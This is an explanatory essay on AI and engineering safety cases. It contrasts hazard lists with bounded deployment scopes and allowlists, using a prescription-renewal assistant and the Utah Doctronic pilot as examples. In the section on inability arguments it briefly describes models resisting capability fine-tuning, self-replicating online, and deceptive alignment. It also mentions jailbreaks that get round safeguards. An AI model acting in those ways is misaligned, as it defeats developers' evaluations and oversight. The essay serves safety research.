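# Safety cases that certify a bounded deployment scope instead of listing hazards

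## What a safety case claims, and for what scope

A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and offshore oil platforms write safety cases, as do suppliers of military equipment, usually for a regulator or customer who must decide whether the system may operate. A safety case usually lists the ways the system could cause harm and shows that each is acceptably unlikely. Another approach is to approve the system only for a written set of tasks, inputs and conditions, and to argue that it is safe within those limits and will stay within them. Makers of self-driving vehicles already use written limits like these, called operational design domains. Whether the same approach suits AI systems that run on language models is a newer question.

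Safety cases originated in Britain, where nuclear operators adopted them in 1965 in response to the Windscale fire of 1957, as Habli, Hawkins and colleagues recount in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025). Offshore oil and gas followed after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, the railways after the King's Cross fire and the Clapham derailment, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017. Under the older style of regulation, a company showed that it was safe by complying with detailed codes, whereas with a safety case the regulator sets the goals and the company has to argue that it has met them. A review after the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in Afghanistan in 2006 drew attention to how a safety case can become a paperwork exercise, and Habli and colleagues concede that industries adopt safety cases because they look sensible, without conclusive evidence that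 they work.

### One application in one environment

A much-cited definition comes from the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), a set of rules for contractors better known as Defence Standard 00-056. Under it, a safety case consists of an organised argument and the evidence behind it. The argument has to be clear, convincing and sound, and its conclusion has to be that the system is safe "for a given application in a given environment".

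Those closing words limit everything before them. Showing that a crane is safe for unloading ships in harbour does not show that it is safe on a pitching deck at sea. In *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, Kelly (2003) writes that "Context-free safety is impossible to argue." He invites the reader to try arguing for the safety of an ordinary house brick. A brick that is harmless in a wall can kill someone if it falls off a scaffold. Kelly therefore wants every safety case report to have a scope section with specific inclusions and exclusions (sabotage is his example of something an author might exclude) and a statement of how long the system should last. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) lists a change of role or operating environment among the events that should prompt a revision, even if nobody has altered the equipment.

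The UK Ministry of Defence standard defines "safe" as freedom from unacceptable or intolerable levels of harm, so a safe system may still cause some harm. Somebody has to decide how much is acceptable, and a safety case is meant to inform that decision.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

Engineers commonly break a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, define a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of a particular object. Evidence is an artefact, such as a set of test results, that establishes facts people can trust. The argument is the rule that gets a reader from the evidence to the claim. One of Kelly's examples concerns the software that controls an industrial press, and a small piece of it, slightly expanded, fits in four lines:

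- Claim: once the press has passed its point of no return, it can close unintentionally only if a component fails.
- Argument: if every combination of faults that could close the press includes a failed component, and tests aimed at this danger turn up no exception, the claim is credible.
- Evidence: a fault tree, which is a diagram of the combinations of faults that lead to a given event.
- Evidence: the results of the tests.

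Safety cases tend to leave out the argument that links the evidence to the claim. Kelly had reviewed safety cases with hundreds of pages of fault trees and tables but little explanation of how these related to the safety objectives, so readers had to guess at the reasoning. He points out that a company can have a document titled "Safety Case" and still have no safety case. For an AI model, the claim might be that the model cannot perform some harmful task, with evaluation results as the evidence. The developer then has to explain why a model that fails at the task in the evaluation would also be unable to do it in the world, which is often the hardest part to write.

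### An assistant that renews prescriptions

Suppose a clinic wants to use a language-model assistant to renew repeat prescriptions. Patients write to it when their tablets run low, and it can send a renewal to the pharmacy. It handles only a fixed list of medicines, at this one clinic. This example is enough to distinguish three words that people often confuse.

The UK Ministry of Defence defines harm as death, physical or psychological injury, or short-term or long-term damage to health. A hazard is a condition or behaviour of the system that can lead to harm, though the ministry's definition also includes damage to equipment, property and the environment. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. If a patient on a blood thinner develops a stomach ulcer and the assistant renews the drug anyway, the renewal is the hazard and internal bleeding is the harm. The risk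 depends on how often such patients ask for renewals, how often the assistant misses the ulcer, how often a pharmacist catches the mistake, and how badly the patient bleeds if nobody does.

A hazard can occur many times before anyone gets hurt, so a clean injury record is weak evidence that the hazard is under control. The same hazard can also carry a different risk in a different place. A missed ulcer, for example, is a greater risk at a clinic with many elderly patients on blood thinners than at a student health centre. Risk therefore depends on scope, even if the author of the safety case does not set out to write about scope.

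The clinic could argue for the assistant's safety in either of two forms. A hazard-list argument would run roughly like this:

1. The clinic and the developer have identified the ways in which the assistant could harm a patient, including a wrong dose, a missed drug interaction and a renewal for an impostor.
2. Each of these hazards has a control, and tests or records show that the remaining risk is acceptable.
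3. No serious hazard is missing from the list.
4. The assistant is therefore safe enough to renew prescriptions at this clinic.

A bounded-scope argument for the same assistant would start somewhere else:

1. The clinic approves the assistant for one task, which is to renew a listed medicine, at an unchanged dose, for a registered patient who already takes it.
2. Tests show that within this task the assistant issues a renewal only when the patient's record meets the clinic's written conditions.
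3. A gate, the mechanism that decides whether a request is in scope, sends every other request to a clinician.
4. The assistant is therefore safe enough for this task at this clinic.

The two approaches differ when a patient makes a request nobody planned for, such as asking the assistant whether she can double her dose before a long flight. If the clinic relied on a hazard list that omits dosing advice, there is no control for this request and the assistant may well answer it. Under a scope limited to renewals, the request goes to a clinician even though nobody anticipated it, provided that the gate recognises that it is not a renewal request.

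### A real pilot in Utah

Utah has a similar system. In January 2026 the state made an agreement with Doctronic, a health technology company whose chatbot renews residents' prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* permits the chatbot to renew a medicine for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed provider has already prescribed it. The chatbot may not start a new prescription, handle controlled or addictive substances, or change a treatment plan. Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Refill Formulary* lists 190 medicines and excludes injectables and drugs for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. The company offers a physician to anyone whose medicine is not listed. As ABC News reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), the chatbot confirms the patient's identity, asks about medical history, checks a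 national pharmacy database for a valid prescription, and transfers the patient to a doctor if the request needs more attention.

In a letter of 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the AI prescription-renewal program. Its objection was in substance a list of hazards. In a passage that TechTarget quoted, the board wrote that renewing a prescription takes clinical judgement to adjust doses and to watch for side effects, contraindications and new drug interactions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) replied with two restrictions. In the opening phase, a licensed physician reviews and approves every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy, and the AI has no authority over controlled substances.

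Physician review addresses the board's worry while it lasts, but the restrictions on scope don't fully address it. Alan Smith, a family physician who chairs the board, noted that the 190 medicines include blood thinners, which can become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). A request from such a patient would still be in scope, because the medicine is listed and the patient already has a prescription. Utah could drop blood thinners from the list or make the chatbot ask about ulcers and bleeding before renewing them, but either change requires someone to know about the risk from ulcers first.

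Zach Boyd, who heads Utah's AI office, told the newspaper that the system had so far been overly cautious and had often referred uncontroversial decisions to doctors. According to company data cited in Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests between January and September 2026. The rest can't be counted as false refusals, meaning in-scope requests that the gate wrongly rejects, because the pilot's design has physicians review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before anything goes out. About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received no report of a serious safety incident, but a practitioner still had to authorise every request, so the record was evidence about the chatbot and the practitioner together.

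### Which premise carries the weight

Even a safety case that consists almost entirely of hazards has a scope. Concentric's *DCB0160 Clinical Safety Case Report addendum template*, a form for healthcare organisations that use the company's digital consent software, rates every hazard as acceptable or tolerable and then draws a conclusion only about the intended use at one named organisation. Contractors under the UK Ministry of Defence standard must identify all hazards from all credible causes, but only within a "scope of analysis", the contract's term for the depth and coverage of the safety work. Both documents still focus mainly on hazards. The ministry even expects contractors to trace each safety requirement back to a hazard, and to consider looking again for a missing hazard if they cannot.

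Setting a scope requires some account of harm. Anyone deciding to keep controlled substances off Doctronic's list would presumably need a view of the damage they do. Limits on use can also create hazards. The UK Ministry of Defence guidance covers systems that go into use with "caveats", which are limitations that stand in for missing safety information. Under the guidance, the responsible official should consider how people will learn of the limits, how anyone will enforce them, whether they create new hazards, and whether several of them might interact badly. At the hypothetical clinic, the boundary creates a new hazard because a patient whom the gate turns away on a Friday evening could go without her heart medicine until Monday.

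A hazard-list argument depends most on the list being complete, since nobody designs a control for a danger they haven't thought of, while a bounded-scope argument depends most on the boundary. If the gate works, the bounded-scope argument still holds when its author has overlooked a danger outside the boundary, but an unforeseen danger inside is as serious as it would be under a hazard list. The bounded form therefore has an advantage only where the scope is small enough for people to understand what can go wrong within it, and where they have better grounds to trust the gate than the completeness of a hazard list.

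### Systems without a fixed use

Engineers design a crane or a railway signal for a known application. Habli and colleagues, by contrast, use "general-purpose AI" for a model that its makers create without explicitly considering the final system in which it will run. The ministry's definition requires a given application in a given environment, but there may be neither when a developer finishes training such a model.

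Much of the recent work on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, deals with this by examining the model apart from any particular deployment, checking whether it has dangerous capabilities that somebody could misuse, for instance to build biological weapons. Habli and colleagues call this upstream safety and regard it as essential, but they want it combined with downstream safety, which concerns a specific system in a specific place. *Safety cases at AISI*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, defines a safety case for AI as an argument that the system is safe within a particular training or deployment context.

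General-purpose models make both forms of argument harder to support. Lee and colleagues observe that traditional safety cases depend on well-specified boundaries, stable architectures and known failure modes, whereas developers discover much of what a language model can do only after they have trained it. This makes it hard to show that a list of hazards is complete. Arguments from a bounded scope are also harder to support, because Lee and colleagues note that many applications depend on another company's model, which that company may update without notice. The assistant the clinic tested in March could differ from the one its patients are using in June, even though the approved scope is the same. The underlying model can presumably also draft a contract or debug a program as readily as it renews a prescription, so the approved scope doesn't limit what the assistant does unless the clinic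 has some means of enforcing it.

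## Safety arguments built on a list of hazards

The clinic's hazard-list argument rests on four premises: the clinic has identified the hazards of its prescription assistant, each hazard has an adequate control, no serious hazard is missing from the list, and the accepted risks are not too large in total.

It is easy to forget to add up the risks. Suppose the clinic finds forty hazards and accepts each at one serious injury per 100,000 renewals. Each risk looks small, but together they come to one injury per 2,500 renewals, which nobody at the clinic agreed to.

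Completeness is harder to establish, because testing the controls provides no evidence about it. Even if all forty of the clinic's controls pass every test, the clinic may have missed a forty-first hazard. A single missed hazard would overturn the conclusion if it were both common and severe, though even a hundred trivial ones would not.

An author can make a list of hazards look complete by writing broad entries. "The assistant renews a drug that harms the patient" covers stomach ulcers, failing kidneys and conditions nobody at the clinic has heard of. But to show that the control for such an entry works, the clinic would have to test the control on the particular ways a renewal can do harm. The clinic may not know them all, so its tests may miss some of the harms the entry covers.

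### ISO 26262, one hazard at a time

ISO 26262 is the international standard for functional safety in road vehicles, which concerns harm from malfunctions such as a failed part or a software defect. Under the standard, safety means the absence of unreasonable risk. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes how the industry applies it. Engineers identify the hazards, analyse the risk of each and add controls until no single hazard poses an unreasonable risk, at which point the industry regards the vehicle as safe.

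Suppose a software fault could make a car brake hard by itself on a motorway. Engineers rate how badly people would get hurt, how often the car is in a situation where the fault matters, and how well the driver could regain control, which is awkward to rate if the car has no driver. These ratings determine how much the company must do about that hazard, and the engineers then repeat the process for the next one.

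ISO 26262 does not explicitly require adding the risks together or examining how unrelated hazards affect one another, though Koopman and Widen say companies may do so in practice. UL 4600, a newer standard for autonomous vehicles, strongly recommends working out the total risk. ISO 26262 also covers only hazards caused by malfunctioning behaviour, on the implicit assumption that a vehicle will be safe if it does exactly what its designers intended. This assumption is more reasonable for brakes than for a camera system that has to recognise people.

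### ISO 21448 and the scenarios nobody has seen

In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman recalls an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, even though no part of the system had broken. Its training had apparently included neither rain nor construction zones.

Another standard, ISO 21448, covers dangers that arise while everything works as built. They can come from incomplete requirements or from the technical limits of sensors and software. The circumstance that exposes such a danger is called a triggering condition, which here was the yellow clothing. Kodiak, which develops self-driving trucks, explains the standard using four quadrants that sort scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous.

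*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) outlines a procedure for shrinking the set of unknown hazardous scenarios. Engineers look for triggering conditions, correct the vehicle's response to each one they find, add the scenario to a catalogue, and search again. They stop when they have high confidence that the remaining risk is not unreasonable.

It is difficult to know when that moment has come. According to *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023), open roads make it impossible to anticipate every rare case, especially odd combinations of pixels that no person would think to describe. Developers must still determine how much these cases add to the remaining risk. Koopman and Widen add that the standard assumes developers can do enough of this before release.

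### Showing that a model is unable to do harm

A developer of general-purpose AI can't start from malfunctions alone, because some of the worst outcomes could come from a model that works very well. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) start from unacceptable outcomes and look for ways an AI system could cause them. They focus on catastrophes on the scale of billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. A developer has to show that the probability of such a catastrophe during a set period is below some threshold, for example 0.1 per cent. This threshold applies to the whole deployment, so it sets a limit on total risk, which ISO 26262 does not.

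One way to argue that a system is safe is to show that it could not cause a listed harm in any realistic setting, even on an unmonitored server with plenty of computing power. Clymer and colleagues call this an inability argument. It doesn't depend on a deployment scope, so it is attractive for a model whose eventual uses nobody knows.

The work begins with a red team, a group that plays the part of the attacker. Its members list the strategies by which users, or the AI system itself, could cause the outcome if nothing restrained them. It would be dangerous to test most of these directly, so for each strategy the red team designs a proxy task, a harmless exercise that the system ought to manage if it could carry out the real thing. Clymer and colleagues offer three examples:

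| Unacceptable outcome | Strategy | Proxy task |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorists develop a bioweapon with the system's help | Ask a chatbot for detailed instructions | Answer more than half of a set of questions on bioweapon development correctly |
| The system acquires destructive power by itself | Earn money and copy itself across the internet | Open an account on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, using a browser |
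| The system steals a more powerful, misaligned model | Break into the laboratory's servers over the network | Find authentication flaws when given a list of relevant information |

The developer then fine-tunes the model on each proxy task, training it further on demonstrations by people who can do the task. If the model still fails a task, the developer infers that it could not carry out the corresponding strategy. If it fails every task, the developer infers that it could not cause the outcome.

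A developer can prove that a model has a capability by getting it to perform the task, but failure after fine-tuning does not prove that the model lacks the capability. The training examples may have been too few, or may have shown one way of doing the task when the model could have managed another. A sufficiently advanced model might also deliberately resist the training. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that researchers do not yet understand well when fine-tuning brings out everything a model can do. For the safety argument to hold, the model must also remain incapable after release, while it learns from users or people modify it.

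Clymer and colleagues accept that a red team's list of strategies will inevitably be incomplete, so they ask only that the team be "sufficiently competitive" with malicious users and with the AI system at finding them. A strategy the red team overlooked does no damage if no attacker finds it either, whereas a pedestrian in a yellow raincoat can expose a gap in a car's training without trying to. But attackers may have much more time than the red team and greatly outnumber it. Clymer and colleagues note that evaluators might put less effort into finding jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) than users collectively do after release. To argue that its red team is sufficiently competitive, a developer would have to work out who the attackers might be, what resources they have and how badly they want to succeed.

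Attackers can also use methods invented after the red team finished its work. Much of what a language model can do depends on scaffolding, the software and prompting methods built around it, and better scaffolding may appear after release. A developer could watch for such advances and withdraw the model if it became dangerous, but only if nobody else has a copy of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Otherwise, the developer could show a wide margin of safety, for instance by showing that the model fails even easier versions of each task. A developer doesn't need a full list of attack strategies to conclude that GPT-2, an early and weak language model, is unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

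That margin shrinks as models improve. Clymer and colleagues rate inability arguments as potentially strong but of little use for very capable systems, since a system that could automate half of all cognitive work could probably also earn money and copy itself online. OpenAI has already reached this limit with cyberattacks. In August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had yet to release. OpenAI uses "critical" for capabilities that could open an unprecedented route to severe harm. Once a developer can't rule a capability out, it has to argue from safeguards, which Clymer and colleagues call a control argument.

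### Which risks the companies track

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the published policies of twelve companies. Eleven of the policies cover biological weapons. Ten cover cyberattacks, and an eleventh, Cohere's, covers malware. Six cover the automation of AI research. Beyond these hazards, the lists diverge. Google DeepMind and NVIDIA include manipulation, while Naver and xAI include loss of control. Cohere, which sells AI to businesses, is unusual in listing insecure code and illegal discrimination, though NVIDIA also lists large-scale discrimination.

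Some of these policies have changed since. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) still sets the three categories the company tracks: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In May, OpenAI (2026) published another framework to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements, and kept the older document as the foundation. Google DeepMind (2025) described a process that includes systematic risk identification, and in April 2026 it added another kind of capability level in some domains.

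Anthropic made a larger change, substantially rewriting its policy in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first policy paired capability levels with the safeguards each would require. The version in force since July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has a section on risk reports and their external review. METR's comparison still describes the earlier policy.

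These choices matter beyond the companies because, according to GovAI, such frameworks have provided a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Google DeepMind's framework, in a passage that METR quotes, sets its thresholds by analysing "the main foreseeable paths" to severe harm. This method excludes unforeseeable paths, and developers deliberately leave out most lesser harms. A model could therefore pass every check on these lists and still renew a prescription for a blood thinner for a patient with an ulcer.

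### A million rare hazards

How much of a hazard list testing can complete depends on how many hazards the total risk is divided among. Suppose two systems each encounter a hazard once in a million hours on average. System A has ten hazards, and each occurs once in ten million hours. System B has a million hazards, and each occurs once in a trillion hours. A developer tests both systems for ten million hours.

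Each test produces about ten incidents, so the two records look similar. In system A, the chance that a given hazard appears at least once is 1 − e⁻¹, or about 63 per cent. The developer discovers about six of the ten hazards, and fixing them can cut the rate from one incident per million hours to about 0.37. In system B, the chance is one in 100,000, so only about ten of the million hazards appear, and fixing all ten removes 0.001 per cent of the risk. Discovering 63 per cent of system B's hazards would take a trillion hours of testing, or more than 11,000 years with 10,000 vehicles driving day and night.

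A developer could tell the two systems apart by checking whether any hazard caused more than one incident. Some of system A's ten hazards will probably turn up at least twice, while system B's ten incidents will almost certainly all have different causes. The Good–Turing estimate approximates the rate at which unseen hazards will go on appearing by dividing the number of hazards seen exactly once by the hours of testing. System A should yield about 3.7 such hazards in ten million hours, which gives the remaining rate of 0.37 per million hours. The estimate is rough with so few incidents, but it lets a developer judge how incomplete a list is without knowing which hazards are missing.

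Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, makes the same point with road miles. In his example, a vehicle meets an unsafe surprise once in a million miles, and its developer tests it for a billion. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, the developer sees each about ten times and with luck fixes them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, the developer sees 1 per cent of them, and fixing those raises the distance between surprises from a million miles to only 1.01 million. Koopman calls this distribution heavy-tailed because the many rare events together account for much of the risk. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) concludes that a developer who simply drives, waits for a failure and fixes it may never reach acceptable safety.

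Whether real hazards are distributed this way is an empirical question, and Koopman put a question mark after the words "heavy tail distribution" on one of the 2018 slides. The more recent article on edge cases says more firmly that there are too many to catch them all, partly because ordinary things combine in so many ways. A person resting a hand on the pole of a stop sign is probably waiting to cross, whereas a person holding up a stop sign on a loose pole is directing traffic. A car has to respond differently to each, even though its training surely included people, poles and signs.

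The two-system example is pessimistic in treating the hazards as unrelated, so that fixing one does nothing for the rest. If thousands of rare failures share a cause, such as too few people in yellow clothing in the training data, one repair may fix many of them. The 2018 abstract therefore recommends generalising from observed events to whole classes of unusual situations. But Koopman now warns that retraining a system on a known edge case does not always fix even that case.

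Language models have the same problem. Clymer and colleagues call inputs "black swans" if they are too rare to turn up in an evaluation but common enough to turn up in deployment. Rarity offers even less protection against malicious users, because someone searching for an input that would occur by chance once in a trillion conversations could find it tomorrow.

### Ways of finding what is missing

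Safety engineers have several replies. One is to prompt the people who write the list. UL 4600, for instance, includes long lists of things to consider, so that a company can learn from surprises others have already had. Prompts take little effort, and they help most when an entry covers a whole class of hazards, since a thousand narrow entries would cover only 0.1% of system B.

Iterative discovery, the method of ISO 21448, goes further because it can find hazards that nobody has thought of. Kodiak describes its own safety analysis as a living process, unlike functional safety analyses that companies carry out once and leave alone. Koopman and Wagner worry that if the distribution of hazardous scenarios has a heavy tail, a developer may run out of money before finding enough of the unknown ones, even though everything found so far suggests that the vehicle is safe.

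Instead of listing hazards, a developer could measure the total rate of serious incidents, including those caused by unknown hazards. In Koopman's 2018 illustration, showing that a vehicle has no more than one critical mishap per 100 million miles takes about a billion miles of testing, or some 25 round trips on every road in the world. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, notes that any software update or change in the surroundings could invalidate the earlier experience.

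Koopman and Wagner propose that companies keep gathering safety evidence after release. A company may deploy if testing and sound engineering give it a reasonable expectation of safety, and if it has a strong safety culture and a firm commitment to learn from operation. After deployment, it tracks safety performance indicators, which are measurements tied to specific claims in the safety case, and investigates near misses without waiting for crashes. Koopman and Wagner reject later updates as an excuse for a low standard at launch.

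Field monitoring is better at correcting an estimate of the hazard rate than at completing a list of hazards. Suppose system B controls 100,000 cars, each on the road for ten hours a day. The fleet would meet roughly one hazard a day. If the developer had promised a rate ten times lower, it would know within a few weeks that the rate was wrong. But a year of incidents would reveal only about 365 of the million hazards, and fixing all of them would remove less than 0.04 per cent of the risk.

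Learning from incidents is even less acceptable for the outcomes that frontier policies track, because the first incident could be the catastrophe. Clymer and colleagues want auditors to monitor AI systems continuously and revoke approval if new evidence undermines the safety case. But that evidence has to come from early signs, such as a new jailbreak or a rise in capability, and a developer must already suspect a danger to know which signs to watch for.

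The remaining reply is to add a control that does not depend on identifying the hazard in advance. Koopman argued in 2018 that vehicles need a way to detect unexpected situations so that they can stay safe in them. Robotaxi companies now rely on remote staff to help when a vehicle cannot determine what to do. Remote help could protect against hazards nobody listed, provided that the vehicle detects that it needs help, but Koopman cautions that machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in unexpected situations.

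### Safety engineers on the frontier lists

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object to how AI researchers have adapted the safety case, beginning with what those researchers count as a hazard. In safety engineering, a hazard is any potential source of harm, however small the harm, but Clymer and colleagues consider only catastrophes. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model learning the wrong goal becomes a hazardous event only when it threatens billions of dollars in damage, or only if the model is superintelligent and scheming, and who decides. They point out that a model that flatters its users could amplify bias or cause psychological harm, and that an analysis limited to catastrophes omits such harms.

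Clymer and colleagues could fairly answer that they chose a narrow subject and defined it openly. Others cover a broader subject. Buhl and colleagues' work on frontier safety cases, for example, also considers a model's ability to help make weapons. The criticism is more serious if a developer argues only that a model will not cause a catastrophe, then presents the model as safe without qualification.

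Feakins and colleagues also think that too much of this work starts at the end of development. They write that an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and that a flight test without a crash is only one part of the case for its safety. By comparison, an inability argument can look like a developer reporting that it searched a finished model and found nothing wrong. They want the safety case to cover training as well, where a developer might filter dangerous material out of the data.

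Their remedy is largely ordinary risk management. A developer would keep a hazard log, remove the hazards it can, reduce the rest, and record what risk is left and who accepted it. In one of their examples, knowledge relevant to chemical and biological weapons remains in the training data because there is too much data to clean completely. The developer trains the model to refuse dangerous requests and adds another safeguard because this training is imperfect. A named risk owner then decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

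Even this process has trouble with the largest risks. Feakins and colleagues note that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing human extinction, the severity would appear infinite, and multiplying it by a small probability would still give an infinite risk. They turn to the British principle that a risk should be as low as reasonably practicable, which lets a company stop reducing a risk when the cost of reducing it further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. They say little about how to apply that test to extinction.

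Feakins and colleagues also don't settle whether a list of hazards is complete. Their worked example aims to show that a frontier system does not lead to catastrophic impact. It examines two hazardous events, which they describe as two among many: weapons capabilities and deceptive alignment, in which a model hides its real aims from its developers. The example shows how to argue about a hazard once somebody has identified it, but a developer would still need separate grounds for believing that nothing important is missing.

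## Closed-world reasoning and when a list may be treated as complete

Treating a hazard list as complete means inferring that any unlisted danger does not exist. People make this kind of inference every day, often safely. A traveller who finds no flight from Vancouver to Toulouse in an airline's timetable will conclude that the airline does not fly that route, and will almost certainly be right. Whether the same inference works for a hazard list, or for a list of permitted tasks, depends on whether that list shares the features that make it work for the timetable.

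### No flight listed, so no flight

The Toulouse example comes from Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, which introduced the closed-world assumption: whatever is neither on a list nor derivable from it counts as false. Under the opposite rule, the open-world assumption, a missing entry leaves the question unanswered. Take a simple statement P, such as "flight 103 connects Vancouver with Toulouse":

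- Open world: conclude that P is false only if the database proves that it is false.
- Closed world: conclude that P is false if the database does not prove that it is true.

Ordinary logic follows the open-world rule, which sometimes gives odd results. Reiter imagines a database of four teachers and three students that records who teaches whom. Two teachers have an entry for student B and two do not. If someone asks who does not teach B, the open-world answer is nobody, because no entry rules anyone out. Recording every case where a teacher does not teach a student would take eight entries on top of the four positive ones. On a larger scale, an airline with 1,000 one-way routes among 200 cities would have to record 38,800 routes it does not fly.

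Programs often draw such conclusions through negation as failure. Clark (1978), in *Negation as Failure*, describes this rule, under which a program may infer that P is false if every possible proof of P fails. The search for a proof has to end before the program can infer this. Suppose a travel program contains only the rule that a connection exists in one direction if it exists in the other. A search for a connection from Vancouver to Toulouse leads to a search for one from Toulouse to Vancouver, which leads back to the first search, and so on forever. Under Reiter's assumption there is no connection, since nothing proves one, but the program never reaches that conclusion. Apt and Bol (1994), in *Logic Programming and Negation*, explain that Clark required only a finite search because no procedure can determine in every case whether a proof exists. The two methods agree on a timetable because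 it has a finite number of rows, so the search always ends.

Both methods rely on the list being complete. *Complete Knowledge Assumption*, a section of an AI textbook, illustrates this with electrical switches. If users report only the switches that are up, a program can assume the rest are down, provided that the users checked every switch and left out only those that were down.

Reiter writes that leaving negative facts implicit "presumes total knowledge" of the domain. An airline has that knowledge of its own flights because it decides what they are. Air Canada has no flight 103 to Toulouse until it schedules one, and scheduling the flight puts it in the database. A clerk might forget to enter a flight, but somebody would soon notice because the plane would have no passengers. The database does not show which flights other airlines operate.

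The best reason to trust that a list is complete is that whoever keeps it controls the facts it records. Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues (2023), in *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases*, consider the closed-world assumption reasonable for student records, because nobody becomes a student without formally signing up. They also describe checking a list against an independent count. If a database holds 218 winners of the Nobel Prize in Physics, and a reliable source gives 218 as the total, any further candidate must be a mistake.

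### Listing facts and listing permissions

A hazard list has neither kind of support, because nobody at the clinic decides which drugs interact or which illnesses make a drug dangerous, and no reliable source gives the total number of hazards for a prescription assistant. Engineers may be able to work through every combination of failed parts in a simple machine, but the result still covers only the failures in their model. For the assistant, concluding that a hazard is absent because it isn't listed is a guess. The guess gets better as people search harder, though only slowly if the hazards are heavy-tailed.

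A list of permissions records a decision about what to allow. Doctronic's list of 190 medicines sets out what its system may renew, rather than estimating how many medicines are safe to renew, so it can't have undiscovered entries. "Not listed, therefore refused" describes what the system will do, and engineers can make it true by building software that will not send an unlisted medicine to the pharmacy.

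Reiter's closed-world assumption is about what is true, but it is easily confused with a rule about what is permitted. *The Open World Assumption*, for example, glosses it as "Everything is prohibited until it is permitted". A clinic can prohibit every renewal it has not approved, but leaving an illness off a patient's record doesn't make him healthy.

### Allowlists and denylists

Computer security has decades of experience with this choice. A denylist lists what a system must block and lets everything else through, while an allowlist lists what may pass and blocks the rest. Many older documents call them blacklists and whitelists. Guidelines from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), as quoted by CodePath, define an allowlist as a written record of the specific items a policy decision permits.

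In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles for protecting stored information. One of them, which they credit to a 1965 suggestion by E. Glaser, is fail-safe defaults, which means that a system should refuse access unless a rule grants it. Their reason is similar to the problem with hazard lists. Proving that a system prevents all unauthorised use would require showing that its designers had anticipated every possible threat. In a large system, some objects will not get enough thought, and it is safer if the system refuses access to those objects by default.

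Saltzer and Schroeder also point out that a mistake in a mechanism that grants permission tends to block something legitimate, which people notice quickly, while a mistake in a mechanism that excludes tends to let something through, which may go unnoticed in normal use. If the clinic leaves a common blood-pressure tablet off its allowlist, patients will complain within days, but if a denylist omits a dangerous drug, the patients who want it will receive it.

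This advantage applies only to things left off an allowlist. If the clinic wrongly lists a drug that needs regular blood tests, nobody has a reason to complain, and the error can last as long as a gap in a denylist. Saltzer and Schroeder call a mistaken refusal "a safe situation", which is fair when someone is denied access to a file but less so when a patient has run out of heart medicine.

*The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security* (Ranum, 2005) makes the most combative case for allowlists. Second on its list is "enumerating badness", trying to keep track of everything harmful. A typical antivirus package of the time recognised more than 75,000 viruses, and some analysts estimated that 200 to 700 new threats appeared each month. Ranum had about 30 legitimate programs installed and thought it absurd to track the larger set. He once persuaded a client with a banking website to list every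 correctly formed web address on the site and divert all other traffic to a locked-down server, so the site could deflect an attack without recognising it.

Executives told Ranum that their networks were too complicated for anyone to list every program they relied on. He asked how they could call themselves chief technology officers if they didn't know what their technology was doing. That's a good reply, but the list would still be just as long. Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone (2015), in NIST's *Guide to Application Whitelisting*, find allowlists most practical on centrally managed computers with a consistent workload, and generally not feasible in homes and small offices, which lack central management. They also warn that organisations will need dedicated staff to maintain the lists, since a security update can turn an approved program into an unrecognised one.

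An allowlist suits a system whose legitimate uses are few, stable and easy to identify. A program file is easy to identify because it has a cryptographic hash, a short value computed from its contents that changes if anyone alters the file. Renewing a fixed set of medicines is a narrow task, but the requests are harder to identify because patients make them in their own words. Something has to interpret a message such as "could I get some more of the little white ones" before it can be compared with a list.

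### Assuming closure and enforcing it

An allowlist limits what runs only if it is enforced. Sedgewick and colleagues describe two modes for the software that applies one: audit mode, which logs unlisted programs but lets them run, and enforcement mode, which blocks them at its strictest setting. The list can be identical in both modes, but in audit mode "only listed programs run here" is a prediction that becomes false as soon as an unlisted program runs. Enforcement makes the statement true, as long as the software works and nobody bypasses it.

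Sedgewick and colleagues recommend starting in audit mode, so that an organisation can find what its list has missed before a missing entry stops anyone's work. The clinic could do the same by logging out-of-scope requests to the assistant for a month while clinicians handle all of them. Until the clinic switches on the gate, though, its safety case can only describe what patients have asked for so far.

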